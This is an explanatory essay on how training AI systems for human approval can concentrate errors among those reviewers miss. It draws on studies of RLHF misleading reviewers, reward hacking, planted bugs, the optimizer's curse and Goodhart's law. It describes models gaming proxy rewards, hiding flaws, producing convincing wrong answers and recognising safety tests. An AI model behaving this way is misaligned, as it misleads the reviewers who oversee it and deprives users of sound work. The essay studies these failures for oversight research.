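# Incidental errors and errors shaped by human approval in AI-generated answers, code and plans

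## Two kinds of error and how missed errors are counted

AI systems write programs, answer research questions and draft plans, and a human reviewer decides whether to accept much of this work. Reviewers miss some errors. How many they miss depends on how carefully they check and on which errors the system makes, which training can change. Developers commonly train AI models to produce outputs that people approve of, which discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they overlook. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether the errors that remain after such training are harder to catch than ordinary ones, and whether a reviewer's record on ordinary errors predicts how well they will catch the remaining ones.

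Suppose a model writes a program to return the median of a list of numbers, the middle value once the list is in order. For a list with an even number of entries, the program should return the average of the two middle values, but it returns the larger one. A reviewer tries it on three short lists, which happen to have three, five and seven entries, gets the right answer each time and approves the program. If the model has had no training on reviewers' opinions, the bug is a slip, much like one a tired programmer might make, and it was bad luck that none of the three lists exposed it.

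The same program could also have come from a model trained on reviewers' marks. When an earlier version of that model wrote programs to find medians, some left the list unsorted, some crashed on a list with one entry, and some mishandled lists of even length. Reviewers caught the first two faults and marked those programs down, but they rarely tried a list of even length. After many rounds of training on their marks, the model's programs sort the list and no longer crash, and when one is wrong, it nearly always mishandles even-length lists. The reviewer sees the same code, line for line, but luck now has little to do with the fault being one that reviewers usually miss, because training has removed the faults that their usual tests expose.

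### Where an error comes from

Without the training on marks, the median bug is an *incidental error*, a mistake that arose without any selection for whether reviewers would notice it. With that training, it is an *approval-shaped error*, a mistake that is present because training or selection favoured outputs that reviewers approve. An error can be approval-shaped even if the model never changes, as when a developer asks it for fifty programs and keeps the one reviewers like best. Training or selection may remove the errors reviewers catch and leave the rest unchanged (filtering), or it may replace catchable errors or correct work with errors reviewers miss (substitution).

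People who test reviewers often use *planted errors*, mistakes that a person or a model inserts on purpose. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 of them into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71. Litvak points out that it is unknown how planted errors compare with the errors in real papers.

Incidental and approval-shaped errors differ in how they arise. Either kind can be trivial or as serious as wiping a customer database, and an approval-shaped error need not involve any intention to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when AI agents do safety research, training for human approval will concentrate their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They expect this even if the agents are not scheming, which they define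 as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

An error that is hard to spot is still incidental if training on approval did not produce it. Bowkis and colleagues list "alien mistakes" separately from the effect of training on approval. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer may well overlook this because people do not usually make that mistake and reviewers do not look for it.

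### How approval gets into training

The best-known route is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already follow instructions. First, people rate the model's outputs, typically by choosing the better of two. Next, a second model, the *reward model*, learns from those ratings to predict how people would score outputs they have not seen. Finally, the original model produces more outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This last step uses the reward model's scores because human ratings would be too expensive.

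*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes RLHF as now one component of this stage of training, alongside newer methods that reward a model when a program can verify its answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. These checks don't use a human rater, but tests that cover only part of a task also score answers imperfectly.

RLHF involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, whether a reviewer thinks it is correct, and what score it earns in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished them in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. On their programming problems, a program was correct if it passed all the problem's tests, about 34 on average. A human reviewer had ten minutes to judge the program and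 could run their own tests. The training score depended only on the two simplest tests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the experiment but accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

Correctness is the *true reward* here, meaning what the developers want. The training score is the *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute for it. A reward model trained on reviewers' judgments tends to inherit their *blind spots*, the kinds of output they systematically misjudge, and can add its own.

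*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the conditions for it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although it is worth one point to the owner and the other two rooms are worth two. If the proxy instead counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so an incomplete proxy is sometimes harmless, at least in this small example. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all possible behaviours,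 including random mixtures of them, a reversal is always possible unless one of the two rewards is constant.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome has to be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the trained system ends up with a lower true reward than the system it started from. This excludes a model that wins more approval while its correctness stays flat, but the broader sense of reward hacking includes this case.

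A model can also hack a proxy reward without fooling anyone. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly, though a person would reject such text at a glance. An approval-shaped error gets past a reviewer only if the behavior that training rewarded also convinces the reviewer. Wen and colleagues treat that as both harder to bring about and more harmful.

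### Counting what reviewers miss

Nothing in the median program shows how its error arose. Training on approval has an effect that is visible only across many wrong outputs, as a change in how often reviewers approve them, so the choice of rate matters. The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer approves. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate, while *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI systems that review code, calls it "false success". Someone who relies on approved work will care most about a third rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong.

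Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong, and reviewers accept 90% of the 700 right ones. The table compares miss rates of 30% and 48%, which are close to the 29.6% and 47.9% that Wen and colleagues measured on code before and after RLHF. The other numbers are illustrative.

| | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 90 | 144 |
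| All outputs approved | 720 | 774 |
| Approval rate | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 12.5% | 18.6% |

The model is right 70% of the time in both columns, but its approval rate rises by more than five points. A developer who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the model had improved.

In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *a* the share of right outputs that reviewers accept, then the share of approved outputs that are wrong is *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)*a*). The result depends heavily on *w*. *More Effort or a Different Model?* takes a value for *w* of 16.7% from a set of code changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Of 6,973 changes that had passed their tests, 1,162 were wrong according to a separate set of verdicts. With that value, the same two miss rates give error shares of 6.3% and 9.7%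 among approved outputs. Better accuracy can also hide a worse miss rate. In the 1,000-output example, if training raised the miss rate to 48% but cut the wrong outputs from 300 to about 211, the share of errors among approved outputs would stay at 12.5%. Users would be no worse off, but each wrong output would be much more likely to be approved.

A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer. *More Effort or a Different Model?* also measures the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects (10% in the example), and averages the reviewer's accuracy on correct and incorrect outputs. In the example, that average falls from 80% to 71%.

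An approval rate does not show how many errors reviewers miss. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so this figure does not measure how often users approve dangerous ones. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, so the miss rate was 86.4%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual.

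A reviewer's confidence cannot replace a count of missed errors either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects.

### The comparison that isolates training

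The miss rate can rise after training even if training did not shape the errors, because the model may have learned the easy tasks. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of wrong outputs on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Before training, the model gets 200 easy and 100 hard tasks wrong, and reviewers miss 40 + 50 = 90 of the 300, or 30%. Training then fixes 180 of the easy failures and changes nothing else. Reviewers now miss 4 + 50 = 54 of the 120 wrong outputs, or 45%, although the remaining errors are no harder to see than before.

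Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, improvements in accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to find. Reviewers' expectations also matter. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the instructions gave the error rate of some drafts as 3% when it was really 30%. Of the 40 reviews, 29 included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client.

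To isolate the effect of training, a study would use the same tasks and the same reviewers before and after training, count only wrong outputs, and not tell reviewers which version of the model produced each one. Wen and colleagues came close to this. They computed the miss rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, did not tell reviewers which version had produced an output, and let each reviewer see a question only once. However, this miss rate leaves out problems that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, which are the only ones where training could have replaced correct work with a convincing mistake.

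### Planners and their reviewers

A *planner* is an AI system that proposes plans for others to evaluate and carry out. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a similar arrangement that he calls "open agency". Some models generate many different plans, a varied set of critics helps to choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under supervision. Drexler argues that separating these roles makes imperfect AI systems safer to use. Most plans are dropped after the critics evaluate them, which is a form of selection by approval. The chosen plans could therefore contain approval-shaped errors even if nobody had trained the planner on ratings.

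Software engineers already use simple planners. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan for each coding task before the agent writes any code. They approved 82% of the plans. Claude Code's users approve fewer, rejecting 39% of the plans it shows them. Neither figure measures how many of the approved plans were flawed. *Waypoint* also cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan before the work starts can increase misplaced trust.

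The kind of error matters a good deal to these reviewers. Someone who doubts a program can run it again on new inputs. But for planning tasks such as Drexler's examples of building a factory and developing a drug, the only complete test of a plan is to carry it out. Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in safety assessments of new AI systems, where a mistaken approval could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

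If a planner's flaws are incidental, its reviewers can estimate their miss rate from ordinary mistakes and allow for it. With a miss rate of 30% and the other figures as in the table, they would expect one in eight approved plans to be flawed. If the flaws are approval-shaped, that estimate may be too low. If the true miss rate were 48%, nearly one in five approved plans would be flawed, and the only change in the reviewers' own records would be a higher approval rate.

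## Incidental errors and errors planted on purpose

To estimate how often reviewers miss errors, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. They can collect mistakes that models have already made or plant mistakes in correct work. The choice affects the miss rate they measure, and neither method is designed to capture errors that come from training on human approval.

Collecting mistakes is slow when a model is mostly right. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a language model. The auditors found six omissions and one invention. The omissions seem minor, because six physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same details 58% of the time. The invention was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it when they worked from the draft, and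 the least experienced one left it in. This miss rate of one in six rests on a single error, and the audit could count only the faults that the auditors noticed.

### Planted flaws as an answer key

A planted error gives researchers a known answer to check reviewers against. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used planted flaws for this reason in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to write critiques, short descriptions of what is wrong with a text, and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, doing the task honestly for some and deliberately including a hard-to-detect flaw in others. Some reviewers saw eight of the model's critiques beside the summary, and others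 saw none.

Reviewers working alone found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries, and those with critiques did so in 78%. But nobody knew how many of these summaries were really flawed, and some of the extra criticisms could have been false alarms that reviewers accepted because the model had suggested them. The writers of the misleading summaries had recorded the flaw they put in, and reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The 54% is the share of summaries that drew any criticism, while the 27% is the share in which the reviewer found one particular flaw, so the figures don't show that planted flaws are twice as hard to find as the model's own.

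OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the results, cites errors shaped by human approval as part of the reason for this research, but the study did not test them. People had planted the flaws in the misleading summaries, and the model had learned to summarize by imitating examples, with no training to make people rate its summaries highly.

### Caught bugs and inserted bugs

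Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the same idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Newer models have long since surpassed both systems, but the study is still useful because it showed two kinds of error to the same pool of reviewers.

The caught bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from programming answers in OpenAI's training data where a human rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs came from contractors, who edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle faults and described each fault as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the original function returned a list of separate empty lists. The contractor's version returned a list containing the same empty list several times, so adding an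 item to one would add it to all.

Contractors were supposed to check each inserted bug against a critic model and keep it only if the model missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critic models and the research team.

The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, though they declined only 4%. They still caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

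Reviewers' critiques covered the serious problems more often for caught bugs than for inserted ones, and contractors rated the inserted bugs as more severe. McAleese and colleagues conclude that inserted bugs are harder for people to catch and more serious on average, but differ considerably from the errors language models make naturally. The inserted bugs are harder to catch partly because the people who wrote them also selected them for getting past a reviewer, in this case the critic model. The miss rate on such bugs is a reasonable test of how reviewers cope with subtle faults, but a poor estimate of how many of ChatGPT's ordinary bugs they miss.

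Errors planted on purpose can be obvious. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had given to critical-thinking questions. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning alone. An answer might argue step by step that a statement did not depend on some assumption and then conclude that it did. A model would rarely contradict itself so plainly, and anyone who compared the conclusion with the reasoning could see the problem. Even so, participants' estimated chance of judging a wrong answer correctly was only 54% when the answer was of medium length, 31% when it was long and 25% when it was short, compared with 71% to 81% for right answers. With only 24 people and seven wrong answers, the differences between lengths are uncertain. The scores may be low partly because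 participants who agreed with the reasoning approved the answer without noticing that the conclusion contradicted it.

Planted errors can also mislead the people who build tools for finding errors. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a detector that worked on planted errors failed on the errors that remained after RLHF.

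### How natural the caught bugs were

McAleese and colleagues describe the caught bugs as more "natural" than the inserted ones because a model produced them. They also point out that the caught bugs are easier to spot, since a person had already spotted each one. A set collected this way therefore contains too many easy bugs.

For example, suppose a model makes 200 bugs, of which 100 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each easy bug and a 20% chance of catching each hard one, so reviewers miss half of the bugs overall. The first reviewer catches 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. Researchers use these 100 bugs to test a second reviewer, who catches 64 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. The researchers measure a miss rate of 32%, although the true rate is 50%. If they could test the second reviewer on the 100 bugs that the first reviewer missed,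 they would measure a miss rate of 68%.

More generally, let *μ* be the average chance that a reviewer catches a bug, and *σ*² its variance across bugs. If the two reviewers are equally good and work independently, the second catches a share *μ* + *σ*²/*μ* of the bugs the first caught. In the example, that is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. The estimate is right only when every bug is equally easy to catch.

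McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor reported a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

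The critiques did not necessarily make contractors four times better at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, not all "flawless" answers. CriticGPT also invented some problems, and contractors may have believed some of them. But more than 6% of the answers may still have been flawed. If the first rater missed mainly hard errors, a second rater with the same skills would miss most of them too.

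These mistaken ratings matter for training as well as measurement, because the answers were training data for ChatGPT and a reward model can learn to overlook the errors that its raters missed.

For the same reason, some of ChatGPT's bugs may have been approval-shaped rather than incidental. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using ratings from the same pool of contractors that the study's reviewers came from. McAleese and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT with a version from before RLHF, so their results cannot be used to tell how many bugs were approval-shaped. If there were any, the caught set would contain few of them, because it includes only bugs that a rater noticed.

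Another way to build a test set is to have experts examine model outputs closely, instead of relying on what ordinary raters report. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what was wrong. The errors come from different sources. For example, experts wrote the flawed science solutions themselves, while all the errors in a set of answers to medical exam questions came from the limits of the model that wrote them.

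On those medical answers, one clinician correctly described the error in only 34.4% of 160 flawed solutions, while the best AI model did so in 80.4%. So mistakes that nobody planted can be very hard for a qualified person to identify. The clinician's low score probably overstates the problem, because the researchers selected the questions adversarially. They also relied on several clinicians to identify the errors, and they note that a group might have done better than one person.

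*FindTheFlaws* also distinguishes rejecting a flawed answer from identifying its flaw. In one test, experts read arguments that all reached the right verdict on whether a program worked, but for faulty reasons. The experts correctly identified the fault in only 26.4% of the arguments. They often disagreed, so some of these cases may have had no single right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that the errors in their datasets may differ from those made by deceptive models or models trained to win debates.

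### Mistakes unlike human ones

Some incidental errors escape reviewers because people would not make them. Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that society has built its checks around human error. Hospital staff count surgical instruments, for instance, because they know that surgeons sometimes leave one inside a patient. Human mistakes also cluster in subjects that a person knows poorly, and someone who struggles with calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders describe the language models of early 2025 as making mistakes in seemingly random places without sounding any less confident. A reviewer who checks the difficult steps closely and skims the easy ones would be badly prepared for such mistakes.

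Unfamiliar errors can be easy to notice. Schneier and Sanders mention chatbots that advised people to eat rocks or add glue to pizza, which most readers would reject at once. Strange errors are more dangerous where reviewers do not look. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can work out who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model could therefore recognize a safety test from details that a human reviewer would never think to check.

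Evidence from software suggests that models make both familiar and unfamiliar mistakes. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites Tambon and colleagues, who identified ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from those in human code. It also cites Fan and colleagues, who found that programs by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, shared common mistakes with human programs. Reviewers do not necessarily miss the unfamiliar bugs more often.

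Schneier and Sanders suggest that RLHF could make models' mistakes more human by penalizing the less intelligible ones more heavily. That might make existing checks more useful. But raters can penalize only the mistakes they notice, so this training would do more to discourage advice to put glue on pizza than a revealing file name.

### Errors beyond the reviewer's competence

Reviewers also miss errors when they do not know enough to check the work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) deliberately created this situation, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The reviewers were high-school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but could not normally solve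 such problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

Palod and colleagues divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. The miss rates below can be calculated from the other two columns because half of the answers were wrong.

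| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Miss rate | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Guessing would make half of the judgments correct, so participants who saw only the answer did barely better than chance. Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces persuasive but not informative. Their figures are a little more favorable to the traces, since people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. Each miss rate is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The researchers did not choose the wrong answers for being convincing, but they had no control over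 how DeepSeek had trained the model.

The choice of questions can raise miss rates further. In a user study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers but only 67.2% of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers attribute the result to their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On such questions, a wrong answer may be convincing without any training to make it so, because it matches what people already believe.

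In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems and showed OpenAI's contractors one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working program and could not run the code. Their accuracy also fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model did not help significantly.

Errors can also become harder to identify as models improve. Saunders and colleagues found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the summaries by their weakest model and in more than 30% of those by their strongest. Much of that difference could be because the stronger model made fewer mistakes. But the larger models' summaries were also harder to critique when the comparison included only summaries in which people had found a flaw. None of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning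 on human ratings. Bowkis and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI safety research might depend on concepts that people cannot understand at all, leaving reviewers no way to find a mistake in the argument.

A high miss rate is weak evidence that errors were shaped by human approval. The high-school graduates who saw only R1's answers accepted 53% of the wrong ones, more than the 47.9% that Wen and colleagues measured on code after RLHF. The tasks and reviewers were too different to infer anything about training from the two figures.

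Errors that reviewers aren't competent to catch still affect what a model learns from training on approval. Those graduates accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones, so a model trained on their judgments would gain little approval by being right and could gain more by making all its answers look convincing.

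## How choosing by approval changes which errors survive

Suppose a planner writes 100 plans. Sixty are sound, and reviewers approve all of them. Another 30 have a visible flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 have a hidden flaw that they catch only 10% of the time. Reviewers therefore approve 3 plans with visible flaws and 9 with hidden ones, which is 12 of the 40 flawed plans, or 30%.

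The developer then trains the planner on the reviewers' decisions until only 3 plans in 100 have a visible flaw. The other 27 plans are now sound if training worked by filtering, but have hidden flaws if it worked by substitution. For example, a building plan that ran over budget might now appear to stay within it by leaving out the cost of connecting the site to the power grid.

| | Before training | After filtering | After substitution |
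|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 60 | 87 | 60 |
| Plans with a visible flaw | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Plans with a hidden flaw | 10 | 10 | 37 |
| Flawed plans approved | 12 | 9.3 | 33.6 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 72% | 84% |
| Approval rate | 72% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Share of approved plans that are flawed | 16.7% | 9.7% | 35.9% |

The miss rate more than doubles in both cases, but users end up with fewer flawed plans than before under filtering and almost three times as many under substitution. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't by itself show that training did harm. The approval rate is even less informative, since it goes above 93% in both cases. The two cases differ in how many flawed plans reviewers approve on a fixed set of tasks, and counting those plans requires a way to find flaws that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

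Real training could repair some plans and give others hidden flaws. If a share *s* of the 27 plans gain a hidden flaw and the rest become sound, reviewers approve 9.3 + 24.3*s* flawed plans. This exceeds the original 12 once *s* is above one in nine. So even if training properly repaired 85% of those plans, reviewers would approve more flawed plans than they did at the start.

### Why training might hide a flaw instead of fixing it

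In this example, reviewers approve 10% of plans with a visible flaw, 90% of plans with a hidden flaw and all sound plans. Fixing a visible flaw raises a plan's chance of approval by 90 percentage points, and hiding it raises the chance by 80. Training on approval rewards the two changes almost equally, so which one the planner learns depends largely on which is easier to learn. On tasks that it can't yet do properly, hiding the flaw may be the only way to raise the chance of approval.

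Adding a hidden flaw to a sound plan would lower its chance of approval here from 100% to 90%. Such a change is rewarded only when the flaw makes the plan look better than a sound one. Leaving out a cost can do this by making the plan look cheaper than one that includes it for the same building. The proxy reward then ranks a worse plan above a better one, which is the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy.

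A developer can also filter plans without training the planner, by discarding the ones that reviewers reject. One review of the original 100 plans leaves 60 sound plans, 3 with visible flaws and 9 with hidden ones. A second review, by people whose misses are independent of the first group's, leaves 60, 0.3 and 8.1. Each review multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible flaws by nine, from 1:3 to 3:1 and then to 27:1. Extra reviews also remove hidden flaws, but removing half takes seven reviews. If all the reviewers miss the same hidden flaws, extra reviews may remove none of them.

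### The optimizer's curse

Reviewers often compare several plans and pick one. In *best-of-n selection*, a system produces *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating. This method favors outputs that reviewers overrate.

Smith and Winkler (2006) analyzed this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They assumed that the estimate of each option's value was unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero. They showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if that estimate happens to be too high.

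Suppose *n* plans are equally good, and each rating is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The winner is then the plan with the largest error. If *F*(*v*) is the probability that one error is below *v*, the probability that all *n* are below *v* is *F*(*v*)ⁿ. This distribution gives an average largest error of 0.56 for two plans, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

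The chosen plan's error, meaning its rating minus its true value, averages zero or more even if the plans aren't equally good and the errors aren't normally distributed. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's rating is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. Since the best plan's error averages zero, the chosen plan's average error can't be below zero.

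The curse weakens when some plans are clearly better than others. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's rating is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best plan wins 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the winner's rating is too high by 0.07 on average, and the best plan wins 98% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

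The curse also weakens when the ratings have errors in common. If reviewers are too optimistic about the price of steel, they overrate every plan that uses a similar amount of it, and the mistake has little effect on which plan they choose. Overlooking a problem that affects only some plans does more harm, because those plans gain an advantage.

A reviewer who picks one plan out of a hundred by its rating also selects for whatever made that rating too high. This can happen without training, and without a planner that intends to mislead anyone. If the plans are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen one disappoints, but the choice does more damage if its rating was too high because of a hidden flaw.

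### Correcting for it

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each rating as uncertain and combine it, using Bayes' rule, with what one believed about such plans beforehand. When true values and rating errors are both normal and independent of each other, and the errors average zero, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*r* − *m*) × *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *r* is the plan's rating, *m* the average value of such plans, *V* the variance of their true values and *E* the variance of the rating errors. If *V* and *E* are equal, a plan's true value is on average only half as far above *m* as its rating is. With both standard deviations equal to one, the top-rated of a hundred plans has an average rating of 3.55 above *m* and an average true value of 1.77 above it. A reviewer who applies the correction is right on average about the plan they choose.

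The correction can also change which plan to choose, if some ratings are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on nine others can be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 is a worse choice than the one labeled 50.

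But when all the ratings are equally unreliable, the formula moves them all toward *m* in the same proportion, so the same plan still ranks first. The reviewer expects less from that plan but knows no more about whether it contains a hidden flaw.

The correction also requires good estimates of *m*, *V* and *E*, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to prior assumptions, arguably more so after selection. Reviewers of AI plans might estimate *E* from flaws they found in the past, which leaves out the ones they never noticed. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of one, and the reviewers believe errors do too, when the errors' standard deviation is really two. They would expect a plan rated 3 above average to have a true value 1.5 above average, when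 the right figure is 0.6.

Rare, large errors cause a different problem. Suppose the true values of sound plans have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and reviewers rate these plans perfectly. But one plan in a hundred has a hidden flaw that lowers its true value by 3 and makes reviewers rate it above every sound plan. If several plans have the flaw, reviewers pick the one that would be best without it.

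| Plans to choose from | Chance that the winner has the flaw | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.81 |

Choosing among ten plans is much better than taking the first one, but choosing among a hundred is worse than either. The planner and reviewers are the same in every row. A reviewer who looked at 50 random plans would have a 61% chance of seeing none with the flaw, so ordinary experience would give little warning. If the flaw didn't affect reviewers' ratings, the winning plan would have it only 1% of the time, however many plans they compared.

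### Goodhart's law

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect indicator of the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. The optimizer's curse is an example. In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure matches the goal over the usual range of cases but not at the extremes that optimization reaches. The table above shows this pattern, since a high rating is a good sign among ten plans and a bad one among a hundred. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart,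 someone deliberately games the measure.

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves strategy. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional Goodhart seems the easiest to correct because Bayes' rule can deal with it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behavior outside the familiar range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how quickly the probability of a gap falls as the gap gets larger. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, so that very large gaps are relatively common. This tail may determine whether choosing from more plans helps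 or hurts, but an average miss rate or a typical rating error gives little information about it.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of language model outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized language models against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

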